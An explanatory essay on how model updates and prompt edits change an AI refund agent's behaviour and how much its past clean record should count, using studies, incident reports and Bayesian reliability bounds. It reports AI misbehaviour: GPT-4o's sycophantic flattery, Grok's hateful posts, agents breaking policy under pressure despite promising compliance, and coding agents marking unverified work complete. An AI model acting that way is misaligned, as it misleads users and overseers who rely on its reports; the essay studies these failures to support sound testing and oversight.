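A reliable warning sign would let the retailer keep the agent's autonomy in safe cases and send only the doubtful ones to a clerk. Sheng and Lu looked for one by testing the model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the new model's probabilities or internal state had moved from the old model's on the same case. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that did not flip, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

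No signal was the best predictor in every test. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's own confidence had a useful score of 0.82 to 0.85, but on HumanEval it scored 0.42 for the Gemma update, which is worse than chance. Adding a measure of how far the two models' word-by-word probabilities diverged raised that score by 0.34, but adding the same measure for the Mistral update lowered the score by 0.14. The sizes of these changes are unreliable because HumanEval yielded only 10 to 17 flips per update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

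Even the good scores on MMLU-Pro depend on knowing that the old model was right, which nobody knows about a live case. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63. That is weak support for routing risky cases back to the old model, and when Sheng and Lu tried it in three settings, only one gave a clear net gain.

On multiple-choice questions, the flips are largely the hardest cases, the ones the old model only just got right. The old model's low confidence identifies them with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro. The same signal mostly fails for programs, scoring between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, so many of the programs that broke were ones the old model had written with confidence. A customer-service agent's work is more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question, since it takes several steps and any of them can go wrong. If that comparison holds, the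 retailer can't assume its agent will still handle easy refunds correctly after the model changes.

All these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of commercial agents. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question, chose settings that make the output repeatable, and had the models answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Larger models that reason may lose fewer cases. The signals might also work better on them, but a company that rents a closed model could hardly test this, because its supplier doesn't expose the internal values that Sheng and Lu used to compute the signals.

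### The same update under two prompts

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested current commercial models on a narrow task. Each model read a search query and a passage and graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. They kept the prompt fixed and tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The task involves applying written criteria to a document, so it is closer to checking a claim against a refund policy than answering an exam question is.

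With UMBRELA, a prompt that has the model give a grade directly, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of passages and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0%, which fits as a share of all judgements. They describe it as the share of the older model's correct judgements that the newer one lost, but that share must be at least 36% to produce a fall of this size. Converted to a negative flip rate, the 28.0% becomes about 48% of the older model's correct judgements.

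GPT-5 Mini was no worse at the task in general. With a prompt called EXAM, which breaks the judgement into a list of questions about the passage, the same update raised exact agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second. So an update can ruin an agent's performance with one prompt and improve it with another. Suppliers test with their own prompts, so the retailer can't tell from their published scores which effect to expect.

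Smaller updates led to smaller losses. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, two of four versions that Google released within three and a half months, the loss under UMBRELA was 2.3% of all judgements, or about 5% of the older version's successes. For most of the smaller updates, the loss was larger under EXAM than under UMBRELA, perhaps because a shift in any one of EXAM's steps can change the final grade. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, for instance, the loss was 4.8% of judgements under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM. Overall agreement varied by less than a tenth of a point across three runs of each Gemini Flash version, so random variation explains little of this.

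In 18.3% of the newer Gemini versions' regressions under EXAM, the model reasoned soundly about the passage and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. This percentage is rough, because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions under study, classified the regressions, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand. Still, a clerk who reviews the refund agent by reading its explanations could approve a wrong payment because the explanation is sensible.

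### Whether the agent still follows the rules

The refund agent also has to stick to a policy when customers push against it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how changing only the model affects this. They wrote a persona that treats rules as non-negotiable and a short memory of three occasions when the agent resisted pressure to cut corners. They gave both to three open-weight models from different developers: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

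Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each of the 12 regulated domains in PACT, a benchmark of workplace dilemmas. They varied the pressure in each scenario: none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule doesn't apply. Each version came with and without an explicit order to comply, which made 96 items. In every run, they first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented the scenario as a multiple-choice question, and finally challenged its choice. A separate model scored the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied.

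Each model ran under four conditions: with the persona and memory, with the same files in a fresh session, without those files, and with an added note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values had not. Five repeats of each item gave 5,760 runs. The table compares the models with the persona and memory in place.

| Swap | Compliance before and after | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
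|---|---|---|---|
| GLM to Gemma | 93.8% to 97.1% | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek to Gemma | 94.5% to 97.1% | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM to DeepSeek | 93.8% to 94.5% | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

All three models received identical files, so reversing a swap would change compliance by the same amount in the opposite direction. Going from Gemma to GLM, for example, would lower compliance by 3.3 points. Restarting the same model in a fresh session moved compliance by at most 0.8 points, and none of those differences was distinguishable from zero. By Kang and colleagues' test, then, two of the three swaps changed the agent's behaviour and one did not.

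The effects are small and the statistical evidence for them is weak. Kang and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one difference is due to chance. A standard correction for three comparisons would probably make the 2.5-point difference statistically insignificant, since its interval already starts at 0.1, and leave the 3.3-point difference borderline. The multiple-choice format may also hide differences in how the agents would act if they chose their own steps. The comparisons are between models from different developers, whereas the retailer faces an update from one supplier.

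Small differences can still matter. A fall from 97.1% to 93.8% means violations under test more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. If ten customers a day press the refund agent for a refund the policy forbids, it would grant about one more undeserved refund every three days.

The agents' promises did not predict any of this behaviour. Every model scored at least 4 out of 5 for stated commitment in every run, with or without the persona, and the averages with the persona ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. The same models then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. A more specific question, such as what the policy requires in a particular case, might have distinguished the models, but Kang and colleagues did not try one. A retailer that asks its new model whether it will follow the refund policy will get a yes, but that answer is not evidence that it will.

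The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1%, taking it from the worst of the three models to the best, but made no detectable difference on GLM or DeepSeek. The note about unchanged values made no detectable difference on any of them. Instructions tuned for the old model may therefore do much less on the new one, even if the retailer copies them word for word.

### What the new model makes of the old memory

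A new model may not be able to use memory copied from the old one. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared four ways of storing the same history: the full transcript, searchable chunks of the transcript, notes that the model writes for itself, and records with fixed fields (such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date). The study used 48 invented histories with 160 questions on each. The answers were random codes, so a model could only get them from the memory. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes and records, then answered questions using their own and each other's.

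The swap changed accuracy by no more than 0.11 points in either direction with fixed-field records, but by much more with notes. Qwen scored 47.2% with its own notes and 33.9% with Llama's, while Llama scored 37.6% with its own and 47.5% with Qwen's. The test Goyal and Ray had planned in advance averaged the two directions, so these effects nearly cancelled and it found no loss from swapping. A retailer moves in only one direction, so it can't rely on that average.

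Most of the trouble came from evidence missing from the notes. In an earlier calibration, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Qwen's kept 85.6%. A team that replaced Llama with Qwen but kept Llama's notes would get a slightly worse agent, even though Qwen scores 91% when given the full transcript and Llama scores 71%. Llama scored 37.6% when reading its own notes, and Qwen scored 33.9% when reading those same notes.

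Rewriting the notes afterwards did not repair them. In all 48 histories, both models working from the notes alone stayed below 90% of the accuracy they had with memory built for them from scratch. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of the 48, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit before finishing. So the retailer should keep the raw log for as long as its privacy rules allow, and check that the new model can process it. Goyal and Ray also tried a quick check of 20 questions per history. Its estimates were off by about 10 points on average, so it can catch a disastrous migration but is too coarse to approve a good one.

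Their study used one pair of small models and a set of fields designed to fit the questions, which favours the fixed-field format. But the advice that follows from it is easy to apply. The refund agent could store each exception to policy as a record of the customer, the order, the rule waived and the employee who approved it, instead of writing itself a sentence as it does now. That would also make the agent less likely to mistake a customer's claim about what "your colleague" said for an approval.

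An agent's search can break even when the agent's own model stays the same. Many agents find stored text with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Goyal and Ray upgraded such a model to its next version. Converting the whole index to the new version raised the accuracy of the agents' answers by 11.9 points, but converting half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0. The system raised no error, because both versions produce lists of the same length.

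In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) counted the negative flips that occur when a team replaces a traditional keyword search with a modern one. On 3,452 questions to be answered from Wikipedia, one replacement found relevant text for 1,422 that the keyword search had failed on, but failed on 63 of the 1,600 where the keyword search had succeeded, a flip rate of 3.9%. On a set of questions that need several passages, the flip rate was about 2% if finding any one relevant passage counted as success, but between 12.3% and 17.3% if the search had to find them all. The stricter count is the relevant one for the retailer, because a refund often needs both the order record and the right clause of the returns policy.

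### Prompt edits and updates that looked small

There are fewer controlled experiments on prompt edits and minor releases than on model swaps, so developers' own accounts of their failures are the best evidence available. Companies have a reason to present their failures favourably, but these accounts contain dates and details that outsiders could not otherwise get.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal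 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update did well in tests on stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it went ahead because the users had reacted well. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

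An agent that approves refunds could fail in the same way, and the retailer's figures might well improve while it did, because customers rate an agreeable agent highly and don't complain about refunds they shouldn't have received. If the retailer judges the agent's record by how few people object, a more sycophantic model will have a better record.

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to code upstream of the chatbot added a set of old instructions to its prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. By removing lines and rerunning the system, xAI traced the behaviour to three of the instructions. One was not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The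 other two, about style, were to match the tone and context of the post and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these led Grok to go along with whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech.

xAI also said, in a passage that Wccftech quotes, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. There is a complication. PolitiFact notes that xAI had edited Grok's public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it among other things not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each edit contributed. On either account the instructions did the damage, and any record Grok had built up on the same model would have given no warning.

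Two of the three lines that xAI identified would count as edits to tone. A retailer's change plan might well approve such edits in advance if the agent passes a test on stored cases, and the Grok incident is a good reason never to waive that test. Even a harmless-sounding instruction to match the customer's tone becomes risky when a furious customer demands a refund the policy forbids, so the stored cases should include some hostile customers.

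The line about shorter replies that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 was an even milder change. Anthropic reports that the line, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent's code worse, and the company removed it after four days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes behind that spring's complaints each reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so people reported very different symptoms. A company that runs twenty copies of an agent and updates them a few at a time could create the same confusion unless it logs which configuration each copy is running.

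## How much of the old record counts for a new version

An agent's clean record still counts after an update, but how much depends on how often such updates go wrong. If one past update in five made agents like this one much worse, even a very long record cannot by itself justify more than 80% confidence in the new version. Any further confidence has to come from the new version's own work. For the refund agent, one day of supervised refunds is enough to show that a large rise in mistakes is unlikely, but showing that the agent is as reliable as before takes much longer.

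### What 3,000 clean refunds prove

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of completing $n$ refunds without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If all 3,000 of the agent's clean actions were refunds, the bound is 0.1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean refunds in a row. The probability that the agent's rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the retailer believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

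The bound holds only for the configuration and mix of work in the record. If 100 of the 3,000 actions were address changes, the record shows only that the rate for address changes is below 3%. The bound also assumes that the actions were independent. If they were instead 300 batches of ten near-identical refund claims, the agent may have faced only 300 separate tests, and the bound rises to 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) recommends replacing a doubtful independence assumption with a broader model and accepting the most pessimistic answer that model allows.

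To count as "clean", an action also has to be correct. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) require that all failures be observable and recorded. An undeserved refund doesn't meet this requirement if only the customer knows about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The refund log should therefore separate bad claims paid from good claims refused. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, a customer who goes quiet after a refusal may still have deserved the refund.

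### Reset, keep, or keep part

Rebuilding the 0.1% bound from nothing takes another 3,000 clean refunds, which is 15 days of supervised work at 200 refunds a day. If a clerk needs two minutes for each approval, the approvals take 100 hours. A retailer that adopted all four of Google's recent Gemini Flash versions on release would have fully supervised its agent for 60 of about 105 days.

Safety engineers have long accepted that changing a system can mean losing credit for its record. Many safety standards allow a "proven in use" argument, in which a long history of operation without dangerous failures replaces some of the evidence that a component is safe. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a history only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised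 Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that, in practice, the compiled software and the processor must be exactly the same, and the history must cover a long period, such as a year or more. Those conditions can prevent developers from improving a machine-learning component quickly by retraining it. Schäbe and Braband note that even fixing a bug usually makes the component a different one for this purpose. Among designers of agent permissions, Shajari comes closest to this position, and does not presume that authority survives a relevant change just because the agent keeps its identity.

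The best argument for a full reset is that past results predict future ones only if the same process produces both. The standard example is the European rocket Ariane 5, whose engineers reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4 and tested it less because it had worked before. On its first flight in 1996, Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4 had, which made a number in the old software overflow and crashed both the main and the backup computers. The software's clean record gave no sign of the problem because it came from different flight conditions.

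At the other extreme, the retailer could keep the agent's full authority until a fault appears. A trust score attached to an agent's name has this effect unless someone adds a rule for updates. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that rises with consistent good behaviour. Agents that pass a threshold such as 0.98 are promoted, and agents that misuse information lose standing. If only violations can lower an agent's standing, a new model inherits all the standing the old one earned. The best argument for this position is that drastic failures after small changes are rare, so a reset usually throws away good evidence. The weakness is that customers and the retailer bear the harm from any fault before it is found.

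Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or discard it. They want to keep part of it, as do Salako and colleagues, who suggest that the rule in IEC 61508 is too harsh because the old evidence is still relevant, though less so. shyanming rejects both extremes for agents, arguing that a full reset makes model upgrades unworkable for an organisation, while keeping everything treats the record as if it were evidence about the harness alone. The difficulty with keeping part of the record is deciding how much.

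### Starting from how earlier updates turned out

Suppose that after 80% of past updates the agent's failure rate stayed at 0.1%, and after the other 20% it rose to 2%. Before the new version has done any work, the retailer should put the chance of the 2% rate at 20%. A clerk then approves each of the new version's refunds and records whether the agent's decision was right. After $n$ clean refunds, Bayes' rule gives

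$$P(\text{2\% rate} \mid n \text{ clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.98^{n}}{0.2 \times 0.98^{n} + 0.8 \times 0.999^{n}}$$

Each term multiplies the starting chance of a failure rate by the chance that an agent with that rate would process $n$ refunds without a mistake. For $n = 100$, the first term is $0.2 \times 0.133 = 0.027$ and the second is $0.8 \times 0.905 = 0.724$, so the chance of the 2% rate falls from 20% to about 3.5%. After 200 clean refunds, a single day's work, it falls to about 0.5%.

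Now suppose that one of the first 100 refunds goes wrong. A failure is twenty times as likely at a 2% rate as at 0.1%, and the calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{99}}{0.2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{99} + 0.8 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{99}} \approx 0.43$$

One mistake therefore raises the chance of a bad update to 43%, and it takes about 156 further clean refunds to cancel that increase. The update may still be fine, since even an agent with the 0.1% mistake rate has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 refunds.

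The old record supplies the 0.1% figure in this calculation, which is only an upper bound. The agent's true failure rate may have been 0.01%, which would fit 3,000 clean refunds even better. With 0.01% in place of 0.1%, one failure in the first 100 refunds raises the chance of the 2% rate to 87%. The results after a clean run are nearly the same with either figure. The retailer can therefore trust the calculation more after a clean run than after a failure.

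### Counting each old action as a fraction

Another way to keep part of the record is to give every old action a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and add the weighted total to the new count:

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{w\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}$$

Statisticians call the Bayesian version of this a power prior. The weight ranges from 0, which is a full reset, to 1, which keeps the whole record. The table shows how much 3,000 old clean refunds would count for.

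| Weight of an old refund | Credited refunds | Bound before any new work | Days of clean supervised work to regain 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 15 |
| 0.12 | 360 | 0.83% | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0 |

The weight of 0.12 comes from a numerical example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. A self-driving car has a clean record from autumn and winter, and its assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On the most pessimistic reading of those beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software the same throughout and leave software updates to future work. So 0.12 is not an estimate for a new model,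 but it is a useful check on an unexplained proposal of 0.5.

A fixed weight puts no limit on the credit a new version gets from the old record. At a weight of 0.12, 100,000 old refunds would support an error rate "below 0.025%" before the new version had handled a single customer. In the car example, the benefit levels off instead. After 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raised the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving could add little. The weighted total also hides new failures. At a weight of 0.5, one mistake in the new version's first 100 refunds becomes one in 1,600, or 0.06%, which looks excellent. If the retailer uses weights at all, it should cap the credit and track the new version's failures separately.

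The weight given to the old version's record is supposed to reflect how similar the two versions are. The retailer can judge that better by checking how often they make the same decision on its own stored cases than by going by the name of the release.

### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Suppliers say their new models are better than the old ones. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much of an old system's record can count for its replacement when the replacement is believed to be better. Their main example is an operator replacing a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software with a new system that does the same job.

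The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Ordinary Bayesian analysis would require them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can do honestly. In one case, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 0.1% of demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The table gives the highest expected failure rate of the new system that those beliefs allow.

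| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

With no tests, a pessimistic assessor must assume that if their doubts are justified, the new system fails every time. Ten clean tests rule that out and cut the figure by a factor of more than twenty. But no amount of testing brings it below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that the old system was exactly at its bound and that the new one is only as good. To claim a lower figure, the assessor needs a reason to think the old system was much better than 0.1%.

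Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's estimated failure rates as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. This is optimistic, though the assessor might think it cautious. In one of their examples, it gives an expected failure rate of about 0.008% after 10,000 failure-free tests, while the worst case is 0.014%. After 100,000 such tests, the worst case is about three times the figure this method gives. The gap arises because, if the old system was poor, a new system that is no worse could still be mediocre, good enough to pass many tests but bad enough to matter.

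If confidence in the improvement is weak, the pessimistic calculation can require more tests than starting afresh. With 90% confidence in the improvement, it took 100,000 clean tests to reach an expected failure rate of 0.0114%. The ordinary clean-run formula, set to 99% confidence, reaches the same figure with 40,394. With complete confidence in the improvement, 100,000 tests supported a claim that would otherwise have needed about 175,000. These numbers are illustrations, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on such confidence.

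The wording of the belief matters as much as its strength. Salako and colleagues found that if the assessor says only "I am 95% sure the new version is no worse", then beyond some point more clean driving by an old self-driving car lowers the guaranteed confidence in its replacement. The statement allows for the possibility that the new version is inadequate precisely when the old one was superb, and this possibility increasingly dominates the calculation as the old car's clean record grows.

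Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger belief: whatever the old version's true failure rate, the new one is no worse with probability $\varphi$. They prove that as the clean record of the old version grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence that the new version's rate is no higher than $p$ approaches

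$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n} + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of clean actions by the new version and $\varepsilon$ is a lower rate that the assessor already has some confidence both versions achieve. With $\varphi = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $p = 2\%$, this is the retailer's Bayes calculation again, and 100 clean refunds give 96.5%. The same formula sets the limit on the old record: with $n = 0$ it reduces to $\varphi$. Before the new version has done any work, even a million clean refunds by the old one guarantee no more than 80% confidence, and 3,000 guarantee less.

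This stronger belief is easiest to defend when the change can only remove failures. If the retailer keeps the same agent and adds an independent check that can block a payment but never make one, the new arrangement should pay no bad claim that the old one would have refused. The chance that the check makes things worse is small, so most of the record on undeserved refunds carries over. Less of the record on good claims refused carries over, since the check may block some of those too. The belief is harder to defend for a new model. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues observe that a change meant to improve a vehicle's performance doesn't necessarily improve its safety, and a model's better benchmark scores are evidence only of better performance. For model updates, the value of $\varphi$ has to come from how earlier updates turned out.

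*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) found that the old record helps most while experience with the new version is still limited. The retailer can therefore use the old record to shorten the initial period of supervision, but should base later decisions on the new version's own results.

### Which past updates to count

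The answer in the Bayes example depends heavily on the 20% starting value, which few retailers will know well. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Starting chance of the 2% rate | After 100 clean | After 200 clean | One failure in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 43% |
| 50% | 13% | 2.1% | 75% |
| 72% | 27% | 5.2% | 88% |

A retailer that has seen one bad update out of five would estimate a 20% chance that the next one is bad, but with only five updates the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. It could get a larger sample by including other companies' updates, but some of those would be to agents that do different work under different prompts.

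The retailer also has to decide what counts as a bad update. In Sheng and Lu's results, 3% of outcomes are bad if "bad" means a lower average score, and 100% are bad if it means losing any answer that the old model had got right. For this calculation, an update should count as bad if it raises the failure rate on the retailer's own refunds to a level the retailer would not accept, which is a narrower definition than either of those. Until the retailer has enough updates of its own to count, starting from a 50% chance of a bad update is a reasonable precaution. This adds less than a day of supervision, since about 270 clean refunds then bring the chance of the 2% failure rate down to 0.5%.

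The retailer should settle the definition and the starting chance before it sees any results, and it should not leave the choice to the team that wants the new model live by Friday. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to pick whichever form of prior belief gives the most favourable answer.

### Failure rates between the two, and rare disasters

A new version could have a failure rate other than 0.1% or 2%. Suppose the starting probabilities are 80% for a rate of 0.1%, 10% for 0.5% and 10% for 2%. The probability that the new version is worse still starts at 20%, but after a day of 200 clean refunds it falls only to 5.5%, about ten times the earlier answer. Almost all of that 5.5% comes from the 0.5% rate, because an agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong still has a 37% chance of a clean day. It takes about 800 clean refunds, or four days, to reduce the probability of the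 0.5% rate to 0.5%.

The two-outcome calculation therefore supports the limited claim that the new version is no worse than 2%, but it is misleading as evidence that nothing has changed. If the retailer's real limit is 0.5%, it should put 0.5% in the formula for $p$. Assuming a very long old record, the guaranteed confidence is then 90% after 200 clean refunds and 99.5% after 1,000. The retailer should not reuse these pessimistic assumptions for a different question, such as how much money it will lose next month. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that assumptions which are cautious for one question can be optimistic for another.

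Counting clean actions does little to rule out rare, severe failures, whichever position the retailer takes. A version that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 actions has a 98% chance of passing 200 supervised refunds and a 74% chance of passing 3,000. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) says that successful operation before deployment cannot provide enough assurance for the most demanding requirements.

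The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, shows that a machine can have a long clean record and still contain a lethal fault. Schäbe and Braband estimate very roughly that it had completed 50,000 treatments without incident before its first accident. If each treatment counts as an hour, that is a sixth of the 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure that IEC 61508 would require for its lowest safety level. One of the faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so treatments by beginners gave no evidence of what would happen once they became quick.

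People who try to cheat the refund agent will also get better with practice, so the new version's clean early record is no reason to raise the $100 limit.

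## Testing a new version before it inherits permissions

The retailer can bring a new version of its refund agent into service in four stages: replay recorded cases, run the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one act, give it a small share of real refunds, and then widen that share. Catching a bad version in the first stage takes only some computing and a clerk's time, but by the last stage that version has already paid out money. The early stages use few resources because they leave out much of what happens in service.

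| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded cases | Cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong; the return of known faults | Customers' responses to the new version; kinds of claim missing from the log |
| Running alongside the old version | Decisions on this week's claims; speed, cost and broken tool connections | Anything that follows from the new version's own actions |
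| A small share of real refunds | Customers' replies, repeat contacts, whether payments go through | Rare failures; tricks that nobody has yet tried on it |
| Wider use | Less rare failures; problems that appear only at full volume | Mistakes that nobody reports or checks for |

### What the log has to contain

To replay a refund, the retailer gives the new version exactly what the old one had: the customer's messages and photographs, the results of each order lookup, that day's refund policy and the contents of the agent's memory. The lookup results must come from the log because the live order system now shows the order as refunded. The log must also identify the old configuration and contain the right answer, which a clerk should supply, not the agent.

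Ordinary logs often lack some of this. *Soei* examined 45 sessions of real work by coding agents. The agents requested 3,548 file changes, of which 40 never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would show those 40 as done. The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, and for 186 of them nothing had verified the work since the edit. A two-megabyte history limit, like those in existing tools, would have cut off almost half of the recorded data. Strings that looked like passwords or access keys appeared in 16 sessions. The refund log should therefore record the payment request and the payment system's confirmation separately, keep whole conversations, and strip out credentials before storing anything.

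*Soei*'s log stores no message contents, in order to protect secrets. The log is enough to reconstruct which actions an agent took, but a new model can't judge a past complaint without its text. The retailer has to store the complaints themselves and limit who can read them.

A replay can also show only part of how the new version would handle a conversation. If the new version asks the customer a question that the old one never asked, the log contains no reply. The retailer can stop the replay there and have a clerk judge the question, or it can have another model play the customer, though the result then depends partly on how realistic the imitation is.

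### A paired comparison on 500 cases

Suppose the retailer replays 500 cases. The old version gets 470 right and the new one gets 480. Both would score much higher on a normal day, because the retailer chose disputes, angry customers and cases where a clerk had corrected the agent's draft.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 458 | 12 | 470 |
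| Old version wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The negative flip rate is 12 out of 470, or 2.6%. There were also 22 positive flips, cases that only the new version got right.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows how easily chance could produce a split of 22 to 12. It ignores the 466 cases that both versions got right or both got wrong, since those don't favour either. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 34 cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test adds up the chances of 12 or fewer heads in 34 tosses, then doubles the total to include splits equally lopsided in the other direction:

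$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{34}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{34} \approx 0.12$$

Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. By the usual 5% standard, that is too often to conclude that the new version is better. A split of 24 to 10 would have met that standard, with a $p$ of about 0.02.

The retailer would have needed to read the 12 losses even if $p$ had been lower, because the test gives every case the same weight. Suppose all 22 gains are $15 refunds that the old version wrongly refused. Nine of the losses are the same kind of mistake by the new version, but in the other three it paid nearly $100 to a customer who invented an approval from "your colleague". Those three cases are a good reason to hold the new version back, even though it has more gains than losses. Anyone who learns the trick can repeat it, so its frequency in the stored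 cases is a poor guide to its frequency a month after launch.

For each of the 12, a clerk should note what would have happened, who would have borne the loss, whether the retailer could have reversed it, and whether other cases have the same cause. The clerk should also read the eight that both versions got wrong, because comparing the versions won't pick them out. If the retailer edits the prompt to fix these problems, it should test the edit on other cases as well, because a prompt written around 12 known failures will probably pass those 12.

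### When the same version gives different answers

An agent can decide the same claim differently on two runs, so some flips happen by chance. Suppose the old version always gets 410 of the 500 cases right, always gets 10 wrong, and has a three-in-four chance of getting each of the other 80 right. It averages 470 right. If the retailer ran it twice and compared the results, about 15 cases would go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, though nothing had changed. So 12 negative flips are no sign of damage. The retailer should therefore compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one.

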